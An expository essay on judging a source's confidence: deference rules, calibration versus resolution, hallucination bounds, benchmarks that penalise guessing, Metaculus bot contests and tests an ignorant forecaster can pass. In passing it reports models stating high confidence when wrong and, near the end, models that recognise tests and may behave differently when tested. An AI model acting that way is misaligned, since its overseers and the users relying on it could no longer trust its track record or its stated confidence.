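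To follow Elga's rule, a listener has to know whether the source has already taken his information into account. Suppose a patient asks a model whether a certain tablet is safe to crush, and the model is 80% sure that it is, which makes the odds 4 to 1. The patient has read a review that agrees, and he thinks such a review is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. If the model's confidence doesn't depend on the review, he should multiply the odds by three, to 12 to 1, or about 92%. But if the model learned from the review, its 80% already includes that evidence, and he should stay at 80%. He can't work out which figure is right just from knowing that the model is calibrated.

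A pharmacist could say whether she had read the review. The patient can't rely on a model for that, but he can paste the review into his question and ask again. The new probability takes the review into account, though he then needs evidence that the model is calibrated when given such material.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. He would believe a forecaster who was confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude she was crazy. Likewise, if a usually reliable model gives 95% confidence that the maximum dose of citalopram is 40 grams, a patient should suspect a mistake about the units.

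### Deferring to an imperfect source

Few sources are calibrated at every level of confidence, so a weaker kind of deference would be useful. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) developed one in *Deference Done Better* for what they call modest experts, who aren't certain that theirs are the opinions to defer to. Simple deference fails for such experts. If a listener supposes that a modest pharmacist's opinions are the expert ones, he is certain of that within that supposition but she isn't, so he can't share all her opinions.

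One popular repair to the standard for deference is to have the listener adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that hers were the expert ones. Dorst and colleagues show that this standard is too weak. In one example with only two possibilities, the expert always assigns 80% probability to the false one. If she learned that her own opinions were the expert ones, she could work out which possibility was true, and so could the listener. They would then agree, so he counts as deferring to her by this standard, even though he would lose every bet he let her place for him.

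Dorst and colleagues propose instead that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision using her opinions rather than one's own. They also allow a listener to defer on one subject only, as people do with weather forecasters. Deference of this limited kind doesn't require perfect calibration. Suppose a source makes 300 claims:

| Stated confidence | Claims | True |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 |
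| 80% | 100 | 70 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 |

The source is overconfident when it says 80%, because only 70% of those claims are true. Suppose a listener gains 1 point by accepting a true claim and loses 3 by accepting a false one, so he should accept a claim only if he is more than 75% sure of it. Without the source he would be 60% sure of each claim, accept none and score 0. If he relies on the source's stated confidence, he accepts the top two groups, gains 160 points and loses 120, for a net gain of 40, even though he loses 20 on the middle group. With these 300 claims, relying on the source would never leave him worse off than deciding without it, whatever the stakes. He would do better still if he knew the table, because he could read "80%" as 70% and reject the middle group.

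If a source is overconfident at its highest confidence level, a listener who trusts it can do worse than one who ignores it. Suppose the listener gains 1 point for accepting a true claim and loses 6 for accepting a false one. Given 100 claims made at 90% confidence, the listener would accept them all, expecting to gain 90 points and lose 60. If only 80 were true, the listener would instead gain 80 points and lose 120. Overconfidence is most dangerous at the top of the scale because people make their riskiest decisions there.

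### Calibration without resolution

A source can be perfectly calibrated and still be nearly useless. Suppose that 70 out of 100 claims are true. Source A gives every claim a probability of 0.7. It is calibrated, but it could do this by knowing only that about 70% of such claims are true. Source B gives 0.9 to 60 of the claims, of which 54 are true, and 0.4 to the other 40, of which 16 are true. It is also calibrated, but it partly separates the true claims from the false ones, an ability called resolution.

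The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Source A scores

$$0.7 \times (0.7-1)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.7-0)^2 = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.$$

Source B's squared errors add up to 5.4 for the claims at 0.9 and 9.6 for those at 0.4, or 15 in all, so it scores 0.15. The difference is entirely due to resolution, as one can see by splitting the score into three parts:

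$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(x_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{f(1-f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of claims, $n_k$ is the number made at confidence $x_k$, $f_k$ is the share of those that are true, and $f$ is the share of all claims that are true. The uncertainty is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ for any source that judges these 100 claims. Source B's resolution is $0.6 \times (0.9-0.7)^2 + 0.4 \times (0.4-0.7)^2 = 0.06$.

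A third source is helpful for comparison. Source C sorts the claims exactly as B does but is overconfident about both groups.

| Source | Stated probabilities | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 for all 100 claims | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.9 for 60, 0.4 for 40 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.99 for the same 60, 0.6 for the same 40 | 0.021 | 0.06 | 0.171 |

C is miscalibrated but still scores better than A. A listener who knew C's past results could also make it as good a source as B by reading 0.99 as 0.9 and 0.6 as 0.4. He could do nothing to improve A. If he needed to be 90% sure before acting, he could act on 60 of B's claims and none of A's.

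Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, make the same point about language models. A model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has a calibration error of zero, but it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. A low calibration error is therefore weak grounds for trust unless the developer also reports how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

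### Facts that appear once

Calibration can even be a reason to expect errors. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, is calibrated in the sense that the probability it gives to writing something roughly matches how often the training text contains it. Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that such a model must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts, which are facts it can't work out from any pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. Its error rate is at least roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

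The number of facts that appear only once in a model's training text can be used to estimate how many are missing from it, by a method of Alan Turing's. If a bird-watcher has recorded 1,000 birds and 200 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species new to her is about 20%. The model could answer "I don't know" when asked about a missing fact, but the training text usually gives a date where the answer would go. A model that matches the text will give a date too, and that date will nearly always be wrong.

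Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to questions and to answers of "I don't know." With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the share of them whose question gets an answer only once, $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, $m$ is 364. With 100 million examples and $s$ at 20%, the second and third terms take away about 0.5 and 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated base model would be wrong at least 18% of the time.

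By this theorem, someone who knew how often facts of a certain kind appeared in the training text could predict a minimum error rate for that kind of fact, without knowing the formation history of any single answer. The 40 mg limit for citalopram appears on many pages, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get such facts wrong. The limit for a rare drug may appear on only one page, and the minimum error rate applies to facts of that kind.

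The formula is less informative about doses than about birthdays. If a drug had only nine plausible wrong doses, the term $2/m$ would subtract 22 percentage points, so even if 20% of facts were seen only once, the formula would not show that the model must make errors. Doses also aren't entirely arbitrary, since similar drugs often have similar limits. On the other hand, the theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, so it leaves out mistakes that a model could learn from the old 60 mg label.

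### Why finished models still guess

Developers can train a base model further so that it admits when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers could easily build a system that never makes things up by having it answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. They think models keep guessing largely because of how developers test them. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know," and one gave partial credit.

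Further training can also damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI graphs showing that GPT-4, a 2023 model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) and less so afterwards.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold.

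Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering. If a test penalizes errors without saying how heavily, the right level of caution is unclear, because no policy is best for every penalty. A stated threshold would also help a listener. If a model reliably followed a 90% rule, the listener would know that it was more than 90% confident in any answer it gave.

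Some models already behave roughly like this. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and calculated each model's confidence from the probability it gave to its chosen answer. They then asked the questions again with the option of not answering. Models tended to decline when their earlier confidence had been low, and this mattered about ten times as much as the other factors they considered. When the researchers altered the activations of one model, Gemma 3, to raise its confidence, it declined less often. The models also adjusted when told to decline below a particular level of confidence. But a fifth model, Llama 3.1, declined only 4% of the time, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

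### How many of a model's answers are right

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that penalizes guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and software. Models have to answer from memory, and the instructions tell them that it is better to decline than to be wrong.

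The benchmark reports a model's accuracy $a$, the share of all questions it answers correctly. It also reports what it calls the hallucination rate $h$. This is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, when it could have declined or given a partly correct answer. A patient who has received an answer needs a different number, the share of given answers that are right. Leaving aside partly correct answers, this is

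$$\frac{a}{a + h(1-a)}.$$

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results from October 2026. They include a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which makes it possible to work out figures that the company doesn't state directly. Two leading models differed sharply:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, $a$ | 68% | about 59% |
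| Hallucination rate, $h$ | about 69% | 11% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | about 22% | about 5% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Share of given answers that are right | about 76% | about 93% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the benchmark, but about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. Although Carbon answered fewer questions correctly, its answers deserve more trust. For someone who acts on every answer they get, Fable is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one.

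A low hallucination rate matters most on subjects where a model's accuracy is low. If each model's hallucination rate stayed the same on easier and harder questions, about 97% of the answers Fable gave and 99% of those Carbon gave would be right on questions where both had an accuracy of 95%. Where both had an accuracy of only 20%, the figures would be about 27% and 69%. A patient would hardly notice the difference when asking about a common drug, but when asking about a very rare one might badly need a model that declines to answer.

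Models have improved quickly. When the benchmark launched in 2025, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so about 44% of the answers it gave were right. The current version is harder, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. Everyday questions are mostly much easier, so these percentages don't apply directly to them. Jackson and colleagues also found that different companies' models led in different fields, so a good overall score doesn't guarantee a good score on health.

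### Stated and internal confidence

A patient would learn more from a well-calibrated confidence percentage than from a refusal to answer. But models often state high confidence whether they are right or wrong. Wang and colleagues tested three small reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) on mathematics questions. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses.

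They then trained one of the models with a reward based on the Brier score. Its calibration error fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it had become more like source A. On the harder of two problem sets, its accuracy was 39% lower, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower. The model almost never tried saying "30%," and this kind of training can reinforce only what a model tries.

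Wang and colleagues addressed this by first training the model on examples that used the whole range of confidence. They had it attempt each question 50 times and set a target confidence for each attempt, halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that attempt. If it succeeded 60% of the time, the target was 80% for a correct attempt and 30% for an incorrect one. After this, later training improved both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones.

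A model's activations may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar (2026) tested this in three model families in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They measured how often a model answered each question correctly in 50 attempts, then trained a probe to predict that rate from the model's activations before it began to answer. In one model, the probe's estimates correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy. They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model would state.

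Each probe reads one direction in the model's activations, and the two directions were almost unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04. Two random directions among thousands of activations are usually close to perpendicular, so the low figure is less surprising than it sounds, but it suggests that the model computes its stated confidence largely separately from the signal that tracks its accuracy. In a related comparison, the similarity was up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it had to solve the problem in the same response. If that holds for other models, it may be better to ask for the confidence rating in a separate response.

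Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence. For each question, they shifted the model's activations along the confidence direction by the amount expected to make its stated confidence match the probe's estimate. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced the calibration error from 35.1 to 3.3 points for Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. These models had only 7 or 8 billion weights, and the results may not hold for larger ones. The correction also gives the listener no information beyond the probe's estimate, which anyone able to apply the correction could read directly.

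In the larger models that Kumaran and colleagues studied, stated confidence was worse than the answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But it helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after they controlled for those probabilities. They also found that the models' activations held more information about confidence than either measure revealed. So stated confidence carries some information, but it leaves out some of what the model has available.

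Training can recover part of this without anyone reading the activations. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model that stated confidence $p$ with $2p - p^2$ for a correct answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the model's true chance of being right is $q$, its average reward is $2pq - p^2$, which is highest when it states $p = q$. After training, its calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of its wrong answers stated with confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%.

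The trained model's Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A source with the same accuracy that assigned 36% confidence to every answer would score about 0.23, so training had improved the model's resolution (how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) as well as its calibration. It still got nearly two-thirds of the questions wrong, but a listener could now tell which answers to doubt. The untrained model's confidence would have misled a listener about its accuracy, and its answers would have looked just as confident. A patient who sees only "90% sure" can't tell whether the model is well calibrated unless someone has counted how often its past answers were right.

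## What a track record can and cannot prove

A track record is a source's past claims together with what people later found out about them. Forecasting contests produce unusually good records because nobody can look up the answers in advance.

### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly tests AI systems, or bots, against ten professional forecasters. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026, 173 bots forecast the answers to 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of these questions, and the organizers hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. The organizers then picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that a bot couldn't be selected just for being lucky on the 99. They combined those ten bots' forecasts and compared the result with the professionals'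 combined forecast.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question in each contest. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Contest | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
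| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores use logarithms of probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did, and −0.26 means they gave it 99.7% as much.

The gap nearly vanished in about a year. The remaining difference in summer was far too small to distinguish from luck, but this doesn't prove that the teams were equal. In spring the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a real advantage for either team. Such intervals shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so narrowing this one to plus or minus one point would take about 1,300 shared questions. Four individual Pros still beat every individual bot in summer, compared with nine in spring.

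Other contests gave similar results. An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, and other AIs came second and fifth.

A reader therefore has good grounds to take the bot team's next forecast about as seriously as the Pros', at least on similar questions, even without knowing how the bots reached it. The maker of the bot that won in spring published a description of how it works. Metaculus shared that description but declined to treat it as the explanation of the bot's success.

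### A forecaster who knows nothing

Those contests score accuracy. A record that shows only calibration (how closely a source's stated confidence matches how often it is right) proves much less, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the subject.

The trick is easiest to see with a weaker test that only compares a forecaster's average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe how to pass it. The forecaster says 100% whenever her forecasts have been too low on average, 0% whenever they have been too high, and 50% when their average is exactly right. Whatever the weather, the gap between her average forecast and the frequency of rain shrinks toward zero.

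Calibration is harder to fake because each probability a forecaster gives has to match how often it rains on the days she gives it. If she follows a fixed rule, an adversary who controls the weather can make it rain whenever she says less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every probability she gives will then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can choose her forecasts partly at random in a way that almost certainly makes her calibrated in the long run, whatever the sequence of weather. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected the result on the grounds that it couldn't be true. It took seven years to get from technical report to publication.

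### Why randomizing works

Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a version with only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. The test is correspondingly crude. It must rain on at most half of the days when she says 25%, and on at least half of the days when she says 75%. She keeps two tallies:

- The **excess** is the number of rainy days among her 25% days, minus half the number of those days.
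- The **deficit** is half the number of her 75% days, minus the number of rainy days among them.

If the deficit is zero or less, she says 75%. Otherwise, if the excess is zero or less, she says 25%. If both are positive, she picks at random, saying 25% with probability deficit/(deficit + excess), which favors the forecast with the smaller error.

Suppose she has said 25% on 40 days, of which 26 were rainy, and 75% on 60 days, of which 27 were rainy. The excess is 6 and the deficit is 3, so she says 25% with probability 1/3 and 75% with probability 2/3. Each day moves one tally by half a point. To see what happens on average, add the squares of the two tallies, which now gives 36 + 9 = 45. If it rains, the expected change in this total is

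$$\tfrac13(6.5^2 - 6^2) + \tfrac23(2.5^2 - 3^2) = 0.25.$$

If it stays dry, the expected change is

$$\tfrac13(5.5^2 - 6^2) + \tfrac23(3.5^2 - 3^2) = 0.25.$$

She is no worse off if it rains than if it is sunny. The expected total, ignoring negative tallies, grows by at most 0.25 a day, so after $T$ days it is at most $T/4$, and a typical tally is at most about $\sqrt{T}/2$. After 10,000 days that limit is about 50 days, or half a percent of the record, and this share keeps shrinking even though her errors keep growing.

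Hart proves the result for finer scales differently, by treating forecasting as a game against Nature. Suppose the forecaster knew Nature's plan, including the probabilities of any random choices in it. She could announce each day's true probability of rain, rounded to the nearest 10%. On days when she said 70%, the true probability would be between 65% and 75%, so over many such days it would rain between about 60% and 80% of the time. She therefore has a good reply to every plan. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that in a finite game of this kind, a player who has a good reply to every randomized plan also has a single randomized plan that is good against all of them.

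This last step is surprising because it resembles going from "every child has a mother" to "one woman is the mother of every child." It is valid here because the players can randomize and have finitely many options. Hart also shows that the forecaster needs at most 1,000 days to get the expected error down to 10 percentage points, and at most a million days, or about 2,700 years, to get it down to 1 point.

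The theorem doesn't assume that the weather follows any pattern. But the forecaster must learn each outcome before making her next forecast, and she must choose from a fixed list of probabilities. That day's weather also can't depend on her random choice. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the usual assumption as an opponent who sees everything she does except the randomization.

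### Stricter tests

A tester could look for patterns that calibration misses. If the weather alternates between two rainy days and two dry ones, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, but she fails when the tester checks only the days that follow two dry ones. In their 2011 survey *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra call the instructions for picking out such days checking rules. They report that an ignorant forecaster can also pass any list of checking rules, even an endless one, as long as the rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

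Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend the Brier score instead, because it also rewards separating rainy days from dry ones. They also show that a listener can correct a badly calibrated source's forecasts as they arrive. Each time the source forecasts a 70% chance of rain, the listener replaces that number with the fraction of earlier 70% forecasts that were followed by rain. In the long run this removes the part of the Brier score due to miscalibration, regardless of the forecasts or the weather.

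Even with the Brier score, a pass mark is hard to set. Someone who says 50% every day always scores 0.25, but if the weather were a series of fair coin tosses, a perfect expert couldn't expect to do better. So a tester who knows nothing about the weather might fail a perfect expert by failing everyone who scores 0.25.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that this difficulty is general. Suppose a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes it at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows nothing can randomize her forecasts so that she passes at least about 95% of the time on every possible sequence of outcomes. The proof again treats forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster knew the probabilities Nature was using, she could report them and pass at least 95% of the time.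 Since this holds for any probabilities Nature might use, a minimax theorem implies that a single randomized strategy works about as well against all of them.

Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result in 2008 to tests with no deadline, provided that a rejection depends only on the source's forecasts and the outcomes so far. They also consider a contract that pays a forecaster in advance and punishes her if a test later rejects her. If an informed forecaster would accept the contract whatever the true probabilities were, so would an ignorant one, even if she judged it by the worst case. Increasing the punishment doesn't help, because the ignorant forecaster can avoid it by passing the test. A pharmacist's willingness to risk a penalty is better evidence, because her penalty depends on being wrong about a particular dose.

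Keeping the test secret helps only partly. If the forecaster knows how likely the tester is to choose each test, she can prepare for that mix of tests. But Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy works against every test of this kind, at least when tests may reject true experts up to half the time. A tester whose choice she can't predict may therefore catch her.

### Tests that ignorance can't pass

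Testing several forecasters on the same events can help distinguish experts from ignorant forecasters. In 2008 Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed grouping days by the combination of forecasts made. If Ann knows the true probabilities, it should rain on about 80% of the days when she says 80% and Ben says 50%. That would show that Ben's forecasts for those days were wrong, even if he is calibrated overall. A true expert passes this test whatever the others say. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside her fails, except under a set of true probabilities that is small in a technical sense.

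Finding out which of two models is more accurate also takes less checking than measuring the accuracy of each. Suppose two models give the same dose for 950 of 1,000 drugs. They are both right or both wrong about those, so a tester can find out which model is more accurate by checking only the other 50. This won't tell her how accurate either one is, since they may have learned the same mistakes from the same pages.

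Another solution is to make the forecaster state a complete theory in advance, giving a probability for every possible future. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass such a test, and Pomatto illustrates the idea with swans. The tester picks a number $n$ large enough that the theory gives less than a 5% chance of at least $n$ white swans in a row, eventually followed by a black one. Such a number always exists. She rejects the theory if that sequence occurs, so she rejects a true expert less than 5% of the time.

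An ignorant forecaster might pick at random from fifty theories, for which $n$ ranges from 10 to 400. If the first 400 swans are white and a later one is black, the test rejects all fifty. He can't be sure of passing, but if the third swan is black, he passes without knowing anything about swans. Later versions of the test catch him on a much larger set of sequences. However, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, point out that the tester can't infer from "large" in this mathematical sense how likely she is to expose him.

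People can seldom state a complete theory. A language model with fixed weights and settings comes closer to providing one, because a tester could in principle ask it for forecasts in any number of invented futures.

A tester who knows something about the process can also rule out some theories. If she knows that every day is an independent toss of the same biased coin, she can require the forecaster to give the same probability every day and check it against the long-run frequency. Sandroni and Shmaya consider a slightly weaker assumption, that the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability. This helps much less, because an ignorant forecaster can still pass any test with a fixed deadline, however distant, although there is a sound test for an infinite record.

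For factual questions, the most useful restriction is to rule out probabilities near 50%, because Olszewski and Sandroni's result doesn't extend to cases where these are excluded. Someone who knows dose limits is nearly certain of most of them. Suppose a tester asks whether the limit is 40 or 60 mg for each of 100 drugs, in random order and with half at each figure. The tester counts only answers given with at least 90% confidence. A source that guesses has less than one chance in a trillion of getting 85 or more right.

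Limits on computation can also protect a test from ignorant forecasters. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a test that runs quickly, but an ignorant forecaster can be sure of fooling it only by solving problems believed to be extremely hard. Ordinary calibration tests lack this protection, because a forecaster can pass them using two tallies and a coin.

### Sources that aren't trying to pass

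These theorems concern forecasters who choose their answers to pass the test. Olszewski and Sandroni note that ordinary statistical testing is unproblematic if forecasters report honestly. The retired pharmacist doesn't tally her errors and adjust her confidence to balance them, so these theorems are no reason to discount a good record from her.

A language model with fixed weights has no record of which of its earlier answers to other patients were wrong, so it can't use the two-tally method either. But its developer can use known answers to adjust its confidence during training. This can lower its calibration error without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, and it requires no intent from the model. A listener learns more from a score he can compare with other sources' scores on the same questions.

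### How many clean checks are enough

An honest record can still be too short. Suppose a source gets each answer wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of no errors in $n$ checks is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that such a record leaves reasonably open, at the usual 95% level, is the $p$ for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

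when $n$ is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Checks without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

One error in 300 checks raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The rule also assumes that the checks are a fair sample of the questions people will ask. Three hundred rewordings of one question about citalopram are closer to one check than to 300.

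Picking the source with the best record causes another problem. If 100 models are each wrong 5% of the time and each faces 30 checks, about 21 will make no errors. Someone who picks one of those 21 and applies the rule without allowing for the other 79 will be too confident in it. Checking the chosen model again on new questions avoids this. Metaculus similarly used separate questions to choose its bot team.

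The acceptable error rate depends on how many people rely on the source. A patient with one question may accept a 1% risk of a wrong answer, especially if he can also read the label. If a model answers a million dosing questions a day, a 1% error rate means 10,000 wrong answers.

In 1993 two papers showed how quickly testing becomes impractical. Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered software whose failure could crash an aircraft, for which a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, supporting that figure would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. Engineers had hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure rates. Butler and Finelli objected that multiplying the rates is valid only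 if the versions fail independently. Experiments had found that separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, and proving independence at such low rates would also take too much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after a program has run for a long time without failing. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. To be confident of a billion failure-free hours after a test of feasible length, a person needs strong grounds for confidence before the test starts, such as evidence from how the program was designed. For extreme reliability, then, a track record can't entirely replace knowledge of how the source came to be as it is. Littlewood and Strigini doubted, however, that the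 prior evidence available for complex software was strong enough.

### When the next case is different

A large record can also mislead someone whose question is unlike most of those in it, as with the model whose answers at 90% confidence were right 95% of the time for common drugs but only 70% for rare ones.

In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a stricter standard called multicalibration. It requires a model to be approximately calibrated within every group in a very large collection, including overlapping and unnamed groups, as long as a simple enough calculation can identify their members. Their method repeatedly searches for a group in which the predictions are off and corrects them. In the example, it would change the confidence to 95% for common drugs and 70% for rare ones. If four-fifths of the answers concerned common drugs, this would lower the Brier score from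 0.09 to 0.08. Each correction of a large enough gap in a large enough group lowers the score by at least a fixed amount, and the score can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

This makes the choice of reference class less arbitrary, but each group still needs enough checked answers, and the record has to contain whatever distinguishes the group. If nobody noted which drug each question was about, no calculation could find the problem with rare drugs.

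Metaculus's results show how hard it is to compare forecasters on small groups of questions. In spring 2026 the bot team scored 3.47 points above the Pros on the 21 questions with numerical answers and 5.02 points below them on the nine multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns against giving these differences much weight.

Skill at one kind of question may also carry over poorly to another. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI systems how one event would change the chances of another, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November 2026 that systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse at this than at ordinary forecasting. The experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement but thought the best human forecasters were still ahead on such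 questions.

A source's record can also become outdated because the world changes. A pharmacist who always gave 60 mg as the limit for citalopram could have been right every time until August 2011 and wrong every time after that. In their survey, Foster and Vohra distinguish calibration, which compares past forecasts with past outcomes, from a stronger property called merging, which guarantees that forecasts will eventually agree with the probabilities of future events. The source itself may change too, as when a developer replaces the model behind a chatbot but keeps the chatbot's name, and the old record then describes the previous model. Some models produce text during a test that identifies it as a test, and if a source behaves differently when it detects a test, its record may not show how it behaves the rest of the time.

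## Checking the claim instead of the source

A track record supports a source's next claim only if the source hasn't changed and the question resembles the old ones. A listener who can check the claim itself needs neither condition. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If she tries the prime numbers in order, she will fail 22 times before she reaches 83. If a source tells her that 8,051 = 83 × 97, she can check the answer with one multiplication. She can then accept it whether it came from a mathematician, a language model or someone who guessed.

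The source may have found the factors of 8,051 by noticing that it is 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Learning this would give someone who has already multiplied 83 by 97 no better reason to believe the answer. The advantage of checking grows with larger numbers. Finding the factors of a number hundreds of digits long can take years of computing, while a computer can multiply them in a tiny fraction of a second.

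The check is short because the source supplied the factors. If it had said only that 8,051 isn't prime, she would have had to search for them herself. So a source that can't say where it got an answer may still be able to give the answer in a form that is easy to check.

### A random test for a long calculation

Some answers are easy to check only if the checker accepts a small risk of missing an error. Gasieniec (2016), in *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products*, traces this kind of checking to a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 for the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Suppose a source claims that $AB = C$, where

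$$A = \begin{pmatrix}2&3\\1&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\5&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}17&7\\21&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom right entry is wrong, because $1 \times 2 + 4 \times 1$ is 6. The checker doesn't know this, and she wants to avoid working out the whole product. She proceeds as follows:

1. She tosses a coin for each column of $C$ and writes down 0 or 1 each time. Suppose she gets $r = (0, 1)$.
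2. She multiplies $B$ by $r$, which gives $(2, 1)$.
3. She multiplies $A$ by that result, which gives $(7, 6)$.
4. She multiplies $C$ by $r$, which gives $(7, 8)$. If the claim were true, this would match the result of step 3, so she rejects it.

Other tosses would have missed the error:

| Tosses, $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (17, 21) | (17, 21) | Missed |
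| (0, 1) | (7, 6) | (7, 8) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (24, 27) | (24, 29) | Caught |

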